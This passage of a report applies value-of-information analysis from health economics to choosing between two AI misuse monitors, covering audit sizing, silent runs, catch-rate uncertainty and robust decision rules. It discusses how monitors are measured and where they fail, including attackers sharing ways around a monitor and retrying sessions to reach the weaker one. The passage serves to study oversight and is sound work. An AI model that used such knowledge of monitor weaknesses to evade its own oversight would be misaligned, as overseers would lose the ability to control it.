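In the sample, the net benefit was 0.0692 true positives per patient for using the model and 0.0672 for treating everyone. Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new samples from the original with replacement and recording the net benefit of each strategy in each one. The model was best in 75.9% of the new samples and treating everyone was best in 24.1%. Choosing the best strategy in each new sample gave an average net benefit of 0.0699, compared with 0.0694 for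 always using the model, so the EVPI was 0.0005.

Americans have more than 800,000 heart attacks a year, so this small expected loss from uncertainty adds up to the equivalent of 400 missed deaths or 19,600 unnecessary treatments a year. Sadatsafavi and colleagues concluded that more testing seemed justified, even though the model was already the best choice on the available evidence. When they used data from all 23,034 American patients, the EVPI at the 2% threshold fell to zero.

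In an odd result that matters for AI monitors, the EVPI at a threshold of 1% sometimes rose when the sample grew from 250 patients to 500. In many small samples, none of the patients the model rated below the threshold had died. Every bootstrap sample therefore lacked such deaths too, so the method treated the model's superiority as certain and put the value of further testing at zero.

A developer could easily make the same mistake. If a monitor catches all 20 harmful transcripts in a test set, it will catch all 20 in every bootstrap sample, so the catch rate will appear to be 100% with no uncertainty. But the result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 86%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a full Bayesian analysis with prior beliefs. For the catch rate, a beta prior would be enough, and the Jeffreys prior would give an average miss rate of 2.4%.

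The medical method also fixes the risk threshold, and therefore the relative cost of the two kinds of error. This is reasonable when doctors have agreed on a threshold. A developer who copied it for Light and Strict would set the cost of a miss at $20,000 and the cost of a false alarm at $10, leaving only the base rate uncertain. The EVPI would then be $13,500, about half its full value, and the analysis would not show that the cost of a miss is the most valuable thing to learn.

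## Whether to measure before deploying

Learning the base rate exactly would be worth $13,500 per million sessions to the developer in the running example. A real audit covers a limited number of sessions, so it leaves some uncertainty about the base rate, and it costs money and takes time. The developer therefore needs to know what a particular audit is worth after its costs, and what to do while waiting for the result.

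### What one audit is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from the data that one specified study would produce. If *X* is those data, then

EVSI = E*X*[max*d* E(NB*d*(*θ*) | *X*)] − max*d* E[NB*d*(*θ*)].

The developer considers every result the study could produce, picks the best configuration for each, and averages the net benefits. *Computing the expected value of sample information efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes this value (EVSI) as the expected reduction in expected loss. EVSI is never negative and can't exceed the value of perfect information about the same inputs.

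Suppose the developer reads 100,000 past sessions and labels each one correctly. The true rate is either 5 or 15 harmful sessions per million, so the audit should find 0.5 harmful sessions on average in one case and 1.5 in the other. If it finds *K* harmful sessions among *n* million, the odds that the rate is 15 are

3^*K* × e^(−10*n*).

Each harmful session triples the odds, because such sessions are three times as common at the higher rate. The other factor lowers the odds as the developer reads more sessions. At the average costs, Strict is better than Light by $27,000 per million sessions if the rate is 15 and worse by $33,000 if it is 5. The developer should therefore switch to Strict when the odds of the higher rate exceed 33 to 27, a probability above 55%.

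| Harmful sessions found in 100,000 | Chance of this result | Probability that the rate is 15 | Strict's lead over Light | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5% | 27% | −$16,900 | Light |
| 1 | 31.9% | 52% | −$1,500 | Light |
| 2 | 16.3% | 77% | $13,100 | Strict |
| 3 or more | 10.3% | 93% | $22,800 | Strict |

The audit has value only if it finds at least two harmful sessions, because otherwise the developer keeps Light. Multiplying each of the last two leads by its probability and adding the results gives an EVSI of about $4,480 per million sessions governed.

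An audit of one million sessions is worth about $12,030 per million sessions that the decision governs, or 89% of the ceiling. The developer would keep Light after finding 9 or fewer harmful sessions and switch to Strict after finding 10 or more. With this rule, the developer would choose the wrong monitor 3% of the time if the true rate is 5 harmful sessions per million and 7% of the time if it is 15.

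### How many sessions to read

The developer pays for the audit once, but its result can guide the choice of monitor for many sessions. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) takes both into account:

ENBS = EVSI × (*H* − *D*) − *C*.

*H* is the decision horizon and *D* is the delay before the developer can act on the result, both in millions of sessions. *C* is the cost of the study. A study is worth doing if its ENBS is positive, and the best design has the highest ENBS.

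Suppose the horizon is 20 million sessions, the audit costs $0.05 per session read, and the result arrives before the first session:

| Sessions read | Switch to Strict after finding | EVSI per million | Value over 20 million | Cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 or more | $4,480 | $89,600 | $5,000 | $84,600 |
| 300,000 | 3 or more | $8,000 | $160,100 | $15,000 | $145,100 |
| 500,000 | 5 or more | $9,920 | $198,400 | $25,000 | $173,400 |
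| 1,000,000 | 10 or more | $12,030 | $240,600 | $50,000 | $190,600 |
| 2,000,000 | 19 or more | $13,210 | $264,100 | $100,000 | $164,100 |

The best size is about a million sessions. Reading a second million would cost another $50,000 but add only about $23,500 in value, because the first million is usually enough to make the choice. Medical studies have the same diminishing returns. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, a study of stroke patients, estimated that a new trial would be worth between €1,697 and €7,549 per person depending on its size, compared with €8,959 for perfect information.

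Delay quickly reduces the value of an audit. If the result of the million-session audit arrives after 5 million sessions, it can guide only the remaining 15 million, and the ENBS falls from $190,600 to about $130,500. An audit of 300,000 sessions that reported immediately would have a higher ENBS, $145,100. The larger audit must guide at least 4.2 million sessions to pay for itself.

These figures assume perfect labels at $0.05 per session, but human readers would cost far more. A person paid $60 an hour who spends two minutes on each session would cost $2 per session. The $0.05 price is more realistic for a language model that reads every session, with people checking the ones it flags. If the model is known to catch 80% of harmful sessions and people remove its false positives, reading a million sessions is as informative as reading 800,000 with perfect labels, and the EVSI falls only to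 about $11,450. If its catch rate is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, the EVSI falls to about $8,450, because a low count could mean either that harm is rare or that the model misses a lot of it.

The two-value base rate also gives the audit a higher value than a smoother distribution would. Under a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the million-session audit is worth about $8,680 per million sessions governed. It still nets about $123,700 over the horizon, so it remains worth running.

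### Estimating EVSI in a larger model

A developer with many uncertain inputs can't list every possible result by hand. Kunst and colleagues say analysts long had to calculate EVSI with nested simulations, which could take weeks or months. They compare four faster methods, which all start from PSA output. The regression method is probably the easiest for a monitor, and it works almost as it does for EVPPI. For each PSA draw, the developer simulates how many harmful sessions an audit of the chosen size would find at that draw's base rate, then uses this count in the regression in place of the true rate. The developer repeats this for each audit size. If the study measures several things, the regression needs a summary of each. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* uses two summaries for a trial of survival times: the number of deaths and the total time patients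 were under observation.

*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* used regression to compare 24 possible trials of an online programme for keeping weight off. For each design, the researchers simulated 3,000 trial results, one for each draw in their probabilistic sensitivity analysis. A developer could use the same method to compare audits of different sizes, or to compare one large audit with several smaller ones.

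### Which unknown to measure first

*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* recommends using EVPPI to decide what a study should measure, then EVSI to decide whether a particular design is worth its cost. EVPPI works well for ruling studies out, since a study that costs more than the EVPPI over the whole horizon can't pay for itself. But the unknown with the highest EVPPI isn't necessarily the one to study first.

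The cost of a miss has the highest EVPPI in the running example, at $22,500 per million sessions, but no study is likely to settle it. Suppose a panel of experts has a 70% chance of picking the right one of the two possible values. If it picks the high value and the developer switches to Strict, the developer gains $45,000 per million sessions when the panel is right and loses $51,000 when it is wrong. The panel's EVSI is therefore

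½ × (0.7 × $45,000 − 0.3 × $51,000) = $8,100.

A panel that was right 53% of the time would be worth nothing, because the developer would keep Light whatever it said.

The cost of a false alarm is much easier to measure. Suppose a study would settle it almost completely for $20,000, while the expert panel would cost $100,000:

| Study | EVPPI per million | EVSI per million | Cost | ENBS over 20 million |
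|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on the cost of a miss | $22,500 | $8,100 | $100,000 | $62,000 |
| Audit of a million sessions | $13,500 | $12,030 | $50,000 | $190,600 |
| Study of false-alarm costs | $9,750 | $9,750 | $20,000 | $175,000 |

The expert panel has the lowest ENBS, although it studies the input with the highest EVPPI. The panel would have to be right more than 73% of the time to match the value of the false-alarm study, before subtracting either study's cost.

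The developer should do the two best studies one at a time, starting with the audit, and pay for the false-alarm study only if the audit finds between 8 and 11 harmful sessions. The false-alarm study couldn't change the choice at any other count, and the chance of a count in that range is about 15%. If the developer ordered both studies together, the false-alarm study's expected value would fall from $9,750 to about $610 per million sessions, or $12,200 over the horizon, which is less than the study costs.

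The order of the studies can also depend on how long each result stays useful. A new model or kind of attack can change the base rate, but the value of a reviewer's time changes slowly. If the audit's result were useful for only 8 million sessions and the false-alarm result for all 20 million, the audit would net about $46,000 and the false-alarm study $175,000, so the developer should run the false-alarm study first.

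### What to do while the study runs

While waiting for evidence on a new treatment, health payers can choose "approval with research", which lets patients have the treatment while the study continues, or "only in research", which withholds the decision until the data arrive. Payers often have to decide early. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* reports that 69% of the new cancer drugs NICE appraised between 2011 and 2022 relied on trials in which fewer than half the patients had died.

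A developer that is about to release an AI system has similar options:

| While the study runs | Closest health category | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the current best monitor | Approval with research | Switching monitors later is cheap |
| Release to some users or for some tasks | Approval with research, for a subgroup | The developer can exclude the riskiest sessions |
| Run a monitor without acting on its flags | None | Another monitor is acting, or each miss does little harm |
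| Hold the release | Only in research | The sessions would do more harm than good, or the harm would be irreversible |

In the running example, remaining harm, false alarms and running costs with Light total $87,000 per million sessions, or about 9 cents per session. If the average session is worth more than that to users and the developer together, releasing with Light is better than waiting. The developer can audit sessions as they come in and switch to Strict if necessary.

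Releasing to only some users can be better than releasing to everyone or holding the release. Suppose that a tenth of sessions, perhaps those from new accounts, account for half of the harmful ones. With Light running, sessions in this group cost about 41 cents each, while the rest cost about 5 cents. If each session is worth 20 cents, releasing to everyone is better than holding the release, but excluding the riskier group is better still.

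Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, weigh the benefit of a further trial of a hypothetical drug against the harm of delaying access to it. The drug could be taken by 500 patients a year, and the trial would take two years to report. They estimate that the trial would save 435.5 years of good health by making a wrong decision less likely, and that patients would lose 127.4 years while they waited. The net gain is 308.1 years, so on these figures the regulator should delay access.

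The result depends on what happens to patients who miss the drug. Krebs and colleagues count only the health lost during the two-year wait, which makes sense if patients can take the drug afterwards and benefit just as much. If the 900 patients who go without it could never gain that benefit later, they would lose about 790 years by the example's estimates of lifetime benefit, and the regulator should approve the drug immediately. Krebs and colleagues also assume that all 5,000 patients over ten years benefit from the trial. If the drug's ten-year useful life began at approval rather than after the trial, only about 4,000 would.

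When a monitor misses an attack, the harm is usually permanent, and catching the same attack next month doesn't repair it. Blocking a researcher may also cause a permanent loss, if nobody else will do the work.

Some decisions are hard to reverse for practical reasons. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* suggests withholding approval when it would commit the payer to large irrecoverable costs or be difficult to reverse later. The equivalent for AI is publishing a model's weights, since the developer can't later add a monitor to other people's copies.

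A moderate switching cost reduces the value of a study but doesn't eliminate it. If changing from Light to Strict cost $100,000, the developer would have a 48% chance of paying it after the million-session audit, and the ENBS would fall from $190,600 to about $142,500. The developer could avoid some of that cost by building the system so that either monitor can run.

### When deployment helps or hinders learning

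Krebs and colleagues point out that trials take longer when a drug is already widely available, because patients have little reason to join. A monitor that blocks requests causes a similar problem, because the developer can't see what would have happened without the block. Some misusers will also disguise their requests or go elsewhere, so the rate of harm the developer observes differs from the rate it would face without the monitor.

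One solution is to let a small random share of flagged sessions continue. Strict flags about 5,009 sessions per million, so letting 1% through would release about 50 harmless sessions and 0.09 harmful ones. At the average costs, this adds $1,800 in harm and saves $500 on false alarms, for a net cost of $1,300 per million sessions. Over 20 million sessions, the developer could compare about 1,000 wrongly flagged users who were let through with those who were stopped. This is reasonable for moderate harms, but a developer shouldn't knowingly let through a request that could help someone build a biological weapon.

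Running a monitor silently avoids this problem if another monitor is already acting on its flags. Suppose Light blocks sessions while Strict only records its flags, which people review afterwards. For a million sessions, this costs $20,000 in computing and about $10,000 in review time at $2 per flag. If Strict's 90% catch rate is right, its confirmed flags give as much information about the base rate as a perfect audit of 900,000 sessions. After allowing for the million sessions that pass during the silent run, it would net about $193,600, slightly more than the audit. It also measures Strict's false-alarm rate on live traffic. The audit's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the assumed catch rate.

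If the developer ran Light silently, recording its flags without acting on them, and nothing else was acting, it would give up $115,000 per million sessions. That is more than twice the cost of the audit, and it would provide less information about the base rate.

Some things can only be observed after release. Simulations can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but they can't show how real users respond to being blocked or what attackers try after they meet the monitor. Srivastava notes that planted attacks measure how many attacks of the planted kinds a control stops, but not how common real attacks are, how often the control blocks legitimate users, or how attackers change their behaviour. Real attacks, however, arrive too slowly to replace planted ones. To show a catch rate of at least 95%, a control must stop 59 unsafe actions without a miss. If 1% of actions are unsafe, the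 developer would need 7,211 real actions for a 95% chance of seeing that many. At 10 per million, it would need several million sessions.

A developer launching its first product may therefore have to release something to learn the base rate. In that case, a small release works as a study, and the harm it causes counts as a downside of the study.

### How long a result stays useful

Health economists usually choose a horizon of 5 to 15 years. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* treats this figure as a rough stand-in for unpredictable changes, such as price cuts and new treatments, and recommends testing other values. The horizon for a monitor is probably much shorter, because developers replace their models every few months. The typical change that OpenAI measured between models was a factor of about 1.5. An increase of that size, from 10 harmful sessions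 per million to 15, would make Strict better than Light.

If the developer expected to replace the model after 8 million sessions, the million-session audit would net about $46,000 instead of $190,600, and the best audit size would fall to between 500,000 and 600,000 sessions. If the audit's result also arrived only after 5 million sessions, the same audit would lose about $14,000. A developer in that position should run a small, fast audit or none at all.

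An audit's result can still have some value after the model is replaced, because the old rate helps forecast the new one, so the next audit can be smaller. Setting the horizon at the model's replacement date therefore slightly understates the audit's value.

Results can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because misusers can change their behavior. An audit of sessions that ran under Light provides little evidence of how attackers will behave under Strict. If attackers share a way around the new monitor, its catch rate could fall within days, while the base rate from the audit might still be correct. The developer should therefore plan to measure the catch rate repeatedly. Several small studies spread over the horizon would cost about as much as one large study and would let the developer detect a change sooner, though each would be less precise.

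### Two AI systems that use EVSI

PilotGate, which Srivastava proposed in November 2026, is a set of rules and software for deciding which AI applications a company should test. It compares the expected value of sample information (EVSI) from each proposed pilot with the pilot's cost, and applies a separate risk test that expected profit cannot override.

In one of PilotGate's invented cases, an AI system recommends refunds and a person approves them. A pilot would cost $80,000 and have an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of $151,051, so PilotGate recommends funding it. In another case, the AI issues refunds without approval. A live pilot would cost $200,000, but even perfect information would be worth only $88,629, and the risk rules also forbid the pilot. PilotGate allows a $15,000 silent run instead, in which the AI makes decisions but nobody carries them out. Srivastava gives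 this run an EVSI of zero for judging profitability, because it reveals errors but not savings. It could still help the company decide whether a live pilot would be safe enough, though he doesn't estimate what that would be worth.

In Srivastava's comparison, the pilot with the highest EVSI, $335,104, is for a system that carries out refunds after a person approves them. He doesn't recommend funding it as proposed. The risk rules would block the planned expansion whatever the pilot found, so the $335,104 is misleading. He recommends reducing the system's scope and then calculating the value of a new pilot.

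A fixed risk limit can also rule out the design with the highest net value. In another of Srivastava's examples, that design would earn about $2.01 million a year, but its expected loss of $333,033 exceeds the company's limit of $300,000. Restricting the number of cases lowers the expected loss to $283,605 and the net value to about $1.71 million. The limit therefore costs the company about $298,000 in net value to avoid about $49,000 in expected losses, which the net value already accounts for. That could be justified if the losses fall on people who don't share the profits, or if the estimate of the average loss is unreliable, but otherwise the limit is too strict.

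*HB-PVI* applies EVSI to a much smaller decision, whether to get one more labelled example to adapt its activity classifier to a particular person. With the main set of costs, the EVSI of the next label was exactly zero at every point where the system could have requested one, so it requested none for any of the 47 participants. The policy had the highest utility in 199 of 216 combinations of costs and thresholds.

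A value of exactly zero is plausible here because the system already worked well without personal data and no single label was likely to change the decision. Buying ten labels and using the best adaptation method raised the system's average accuracy score by only 0.002, while the labels cost the equivalent of 0.01.

A developer who copied this rule could stop reading too early, however, because it considers only one label at a time. In the running example, suppose the developer has read 100,000 sessions and found nothing harmful. Reading one more has an EVSI of zero, since even a harmful session wouldn't justify switching to Strict. But reading another million would be worth about $6,070 per million sessions governed, or about $71,000 over 20 million sessions after subtracting the cost of reading them.

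### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic announced a decision of this kind in late November 2026. It voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the monitors that detect harmful requests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that AI companies should slow down enough to manage the risks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling such delays costly and saying that the classifiers didn't yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

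Anthropic also restricted the release of one frontier model, limiting its internal use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted that delay.

Amodei attributed the release pause to the classifiers' failure to meet a standard rather than to an estimate of expected losses. There is no sign that the pause rested on a value-of-information analysis. Anthropic was also waiting for a better monitor, whereas EVSI only covers waiting for better information about existing ones.

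In the net-benefit model, the prospect of a better classifier doesn't justify a pause on its own, because the developer could release the new model now and upgrade the classifier later. Delaying the release makes sense if the sessions in the meantime would do more harm than good, which becomes more likely as models become more capable. If the average cost of a miss in the running example tripled to $60,000, Strict would be the best monitor, and the remaining cost would rise from about 9 cents per session to 13 cents. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the cost per session might be far higher.

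Anthropic had made a different choice in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. That option works when dangerous requests fall within a subject the developer can block. It is less practical for cybersecurity, where harmful requests can look like ordinary programming and blocking the whole subject would make the model much less useful.

A pause can also have benefits that the formula leaves out. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wants governments to put into law, and he argues that responsible practices at one company put pressure on others to adopt them. If the pause led a competitor to improve its own monitors, that could avert more harm than the pause averts at Anthropic. If competitors instead used the time to attract Anthropic's customers to models with weaker monitoring, some of the benefit would disappear.

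## When no single probability distribution can be defended

The million-session audit's value of $12,030 per million sessions depends on the developer's assumption that the two possible base rates, 5 and 15 per million, are equally likely. Nobody had measured those probabilities, so a critic can fairly call the result a guess presented as a measurement. The developer wants to learn the base rate because it is unknown, but can't calculate the value of learning it without first assigning probabilities to its possible values.

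Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call it "incredible certitude" when strong conclusions rest on assumptions nobody can support. They apply the term to some Bayesian analyses, because researchers often have little credible basis for choosing a prior. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

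These critics are describing what RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) calls deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or don't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

### What the evidence allows

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a developer runs Strict, and reviewers read every session it flags. Out of every million sessions, they read about 5,009 and find 9 harmful ones, but they never see the other 994,991. Dominitz and Manski show how to calculate what can be learned from such data without assuming anything about the missing part. The base rate could be anywhere from 9 per million, if no unseen session is harmful, to 995,000 per million, if they all are. Running Strict for another year wouldn't narrow this range.

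The range narrows a lot under the weak assumption that unflagged sessions are no more likely to be harmful than flagged ones, which lowers the upper limit to about 1,800 per million. If reviewers also read 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find nothing harmful, the upper limit falls to about 39 per million by the rule of three. Assuming that Strict catches exactly 90% of harmful sessions would give a single figure, 10 per million, but that assumption is much harder to defend. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

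A developer can make only the assumptions that seem defensible and keep every probability distribution consistent with them. This set of distributions is called a credal set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is known only to be between 28% and 70%. In the Light and Strict example, suppose the evidence shows only that the probability of the higher base rate is between 20% and 80%.

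### The range of ordinary values

Iskandar separates two questions that a developer with a credal set might ask about information. The first is how much the ordinary value of information varies across the distributions in that set. The second is what the information is worth to a developer whose decision rule doesn't require a single distribution.

The value of learning the base rate depends on *p*, the chance that 15 sessions per million are harmful rather than 5. At the average costs, Strict is better by $27,000 per million sessions if 15 are harmful, and Light is better by $33,000 if 5 are. If *p* is below 0.55, Light is the better choice before the base rate is known, and learning the base rate is worth $27,000 × *p* per million sessions. If *p* is above 0.55, Strict is the better choice, and learning the base rate is worth $33,000 × (1 − *p*).

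| Chance of the higher base rate | Best today | EVPPI, base rate | EVPPI, cost of a miss | EVPPI, cost of a false alarm | Net value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Light | $5,400 | $6,300 | $750 | $38,000 |
| 50% | Light | $13,500 | $22,500 | $9,750 | $190,600 |
| 55% | Tie | $14,850 | $25,200 | $11,250 | $216,800 |
| 80% | Strict | $6,600 | $23,700 | $3,750 | $56,800 |

The EVPPIs are per million sessions. The last column is the ENBS of the million-session audit over a horizon of 20 million sessions.

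The choice of monitor depends on *p*, so the evidence doesn't settle it. But the audit is worth more than it costs at every value of *p* from 20% to 80%, and the three unknowns keep the same order of importance across that range. The critic is right that $13,500 is too precise, though the developer should still buy the audit. The audit is worthwhile whenever *p* is between about 12% and 90%, so someone who rejects the range of 20% to 80% only has to decide whether *p* could be outside those wider limits.

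With a shorter horizon, the conclusion depends on *p*. If the result would guide only 8 million sessions, the audit would gain about $46,000 at *p* = 50% but lose about $15,000 at 20%. The developer would then have to admit that the case for the audit rests on an assumption about *p*.

### Why checking the extremes isn't enough

The EVPPI of the base rate is $5,400 at one end of the range and $6,600 at the other, but it reaches $14,850 in between. A developer who checked only the ends would miss more than half of the highest value. Iskandar proves why this happens for perfect information about everything. EVPI is the lowest expected regret of any option:

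EVPI = min*d* E[regret of *d*].

Each option's expected regret changes linearly with the probabilities, and EVPI is the lowest of these expected regrets. The lowest of several straight lines can peak where two options tie, but it can't dip between the ends. The lowest EVPI in a credal set is therefore always at one of its extreme distributions, while the highest may be at a mixture of them. The base rate's EVPPI follows the same pattern here because the other inputs enter the calculation only through their averages.

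In general, EVPPI and EVSI are less predictable. Iskandar constructs a case in which partial information is worth nothing at either extreme but about 0.36 units of net benefit in between. If one option is best under every allowed distribution, the highest value is at an extreme, but the lowest may be between the extremes. Developers therefore need to search inside the set.

Iskandar also bounds how much the EVPI can change when the probabilities change slightly. If two distributions never differ by more than 10 percentage points on the probability of any event, their EVPIs can't differ by more than 10% of the widest range in any option's regret. In the running example, Light's regret has the widest range, from zero to $121,500, so the EVPIs differ by at most $12,150 per million sessions.

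Iskandar's example is a choice between standard care and a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Researchers could defend three estimates of how well the drug works, two of patients' risk of going to hospital and two of their risk of dying there, which gives 12 distributions. Under his reference distribution, the drug is better by about £150 per patient and the EVPI is £329.

Across the 12 distributions and all mixtures of them, the EVPI ranges from £84 to £514 per patient, and which treatment is better also varies. Research that needs an EVPI of at least £50 per patient to be worthwhile meets that threshold under every distribution, while research that needs £800 never does. If the threshold is £250, the research is clearly worthwhile under the reference distribution but not under every distribution in the set.

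The £514 comes from a mixture of two distributions, weighted 37% and 63%, under which the two treatments tie. The highest EVPI among the 12 original distributions is only £349. The upper limit therefore depends on whether the analyst accepts mixtures as possible beliefs or treats the 12 as separate scenarios, and the evidence can't determine which approach is right.

### Choosing by the worst case

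A developer who has only a range of values still needs a rule for choosing a monitor. One rule, which Iskandar calls Γ-maximin, is to pick the option with the highest worst-case expected net benefit. If *p* can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, Light's expected net benefit is at least $77,000 per million sessions and Strict's is at least $56,000, so a developer who follows the rule picks Light.

Both of those worst cases occur when harm is rare, because a monitor then has little to prevent. That is an odd case for a cautious developer to guard against. If the developer instead adds up the remaining harm and the monitor's costs, the worst case occurs when harm is common. The expected total is then at most $111,000 with Light and $96,000 with Strict, so the developer would choose Strict under the same rule. The only change is the zero point from which outcomes are measured. Developers who use this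 rule for monitors should probably apply it to total losses, since those are what people fear.

The value of information also changes under this rule. Learning the base rate would raise the guaranteed net benefit by $5,400, or lower the guaranteed total loss by $6,600. In the chemotherapy example, perfect information is worth £189 under this rule.

That figure is inside the ordinary range, but such figures can fall outside it. Iskandar gives an example with two options and two states. One option gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. Under any single distribution, perfect information is worth at most 1. A worst-case chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities can guarantee only −1 without the information and 1 with it, so the information is worth 2 to that person. If the chooser may toss a coin between the options, they can guarantee an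 average of 0 without the information, and its value falls to 1.

Information can even have negative value under this rule if the chooser has to act on it. Developers can avoid that by staying free to ignore a study's result.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage criticised worst-case reasoning as too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same state. A practical advantage for monitors is that the zero point cancels out in this comparison, so the developer gets the same answer from net benefits and from total losses.

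*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models of climate and the economy, says that choosing by the worst case is often too conservative and that minimax regret is less so. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) prefers minimax regret, partly because it penalises ignoring data that could have been very informative.

A developer doesn't have to apply the rule to every input. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each structure but gives the structures themselves no probabilities, and then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The same approach gives these results for Light and Strict:

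| Inputs with no probabilities | Light's highest regret | Strict's highest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $19,500 | $25,500 | Light |
| Base rate | $27,000 | $33,000 | Light |
| Cost of a miss | $45,000 | $51,000 | Light |
| Base rate and cost of a miss | $99,000 | $57,000 | Strict |
| All three | $121,500 | $79,500 | Strict |

A developer who distrusts the probabilities for either the base rate or the cost of a miss, but not both, would keep Light. If the developer distrusts both, they would choose Strict, because Light's regret is very large when harm is common and costly.

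A serious weakness of the rule is that its answer depends on the most extreme states in the list. If the high value for a false alarm were $25 instead of $15, Strict's highest regret would rise to $127,000 and the choice in the last row would go back to Light, however unlikely the $25 was. Dominitz and Manski accept that the choice can change markedly with the list of states, and say the list should be realistic. But deciding which extreme values are realistic is a lot like deciding which have a negligible probability.

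Minimax regret also depends on probabilities in another sense. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) notes that a minimax rule can be read as the best choice under a least favourable prior, the distribution that makes the decision hardest. Suppose the developer can send a random share of sessions to each monitor. Sending about 60% to Strict gives the smallest maximum regret, about $48,000. This split would also be a best choice for someone who assigned a 40% chance to the worst state for Light, a 60% chance to the worst state for Strict, and no chance to the other six. Those probabilities come entirely from the sizes of the possible errors, and no evidence supports them. The split is also insecure, because an attacker could retry until a session went to Light.

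The rule is more convincing as a way to plan studies. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticises the custom of designing trials to keep one error probability at 5% and the other at 10% to 20%, because it ignores how much patients lose from each error. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, propose choosing a sample size that keeps regret below a set amount, ε, whichever state is true. They suggest setting ε at the smallest difference that matters to patients.

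Suppose the base rate could be anywhere from 5 to 15 per million, and we assign no probabilities within that range. At the average costs, a developer who keeps Light without an audit could lose up to $27,000 per million sessions. If the developer instead audited a million sessions and switched to Strict on finding 11 or more harmful ones, the expected loss from choosing the wrong monitor would be at most about $3,800 for any base rate in that range. This calculation leaves out the audit's cost, but it supports the audit without using the disputed 50%.

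Minimax regret is easy to calculate with two monitors and one count. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) reports that exact minimax regret rules are known in very few cases, so most realistic problems need numerical approximation. *Learning Against Nature* shows that some regret can remain even with infinite data when the process that produces the data is itself uncertain. An audit has this problem when its grader's catch rate is unknown.

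### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, analysts start with the options and look for the conditions in which each one fails. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to test strategies against many plausible futures rather than to make better predictions. Analysts run each option through these futures, find what the bad outcomes have in common, and use this to improve the options.

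For Light, the condition is simple. Strict has the higher net benefit when

*N* × *L* > $60,000 + 15,000 × *c*.

The left side is the expected loss per million sessions without a monitor. If a false alarm costs $10, Light is the wrong choice when that loss is above $210,000. The developer therefore only needs to ask experts whether the loss is likely to be above or below $210,000, not for separate distributions for the base rate and the cost of a miss.

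The next step is to look for a plan that works acceptably under both answers. For example, the developer could run Light, keep Strict ready, and switch if reviewers confirm more than 6.3 harmful sessions among Light's flags per million sessions monitored. At a 60% catch rate, that corresponds to a base rate of 10.5 per million. If harm turns out to be common, this plan limits how long the developer is exposed, unlike running Light alone. It would fail if attackers learned to evade Light, because confirmed flags would then fall while harm increased.

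This method is useful when people disagree about values as well as facts. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) recommends starting from a wide range of ethical and factual views, finding which combinations change how the options rank, and looking for actions that people with different views can accept. A board that can't agree on the value of preventing a death could still agree on the plan with a trigger.

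However, robust decision making often ends with a list of trade-offs instead of a choice. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include and what counts as failure. If they report that Light is best in five of eight futures, readers will probably take this as a 62.5% chance that Light is best, which brings back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method's suitability for frontier AI largely untested.

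### When one loss could outweigh everything else

The cost of a miss is hardest to estimate when a few misses could be catastrophic. In the running example, the mean cost of a miss is $20,000, just below the $21,000 threshold above which Strict is worth more than Light. A 1-in-100,000 chance that a miss causes a further $100 million loss adds $1,000 to the mean, raising it to the threshold.

No realistic amount of monitoring data could rule that chance out. By the rule of three, the developer would need to observe about 300,000 misses without such a loss. With 10 harmful sessions per million and no monitor running, that would take about 30 billion sessions.

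Some loss distributions have an infinite mean. Suppose every miss costs at least $1,000, and losses ten times as large are always ten times as rare. Each tenfold increase in the largest possible loss then adds about $2,300 to the mean. If losses can't exceed $1 billion, the mean is about $14,800 and Light is better. If they can reach $1 trillion, the mean is about $21,700 and Strict is better. With no upper limit, the mean is infinite. The choice therefore depends on the largest possible loss, and ordinary incidents provide almost no evidence about it.

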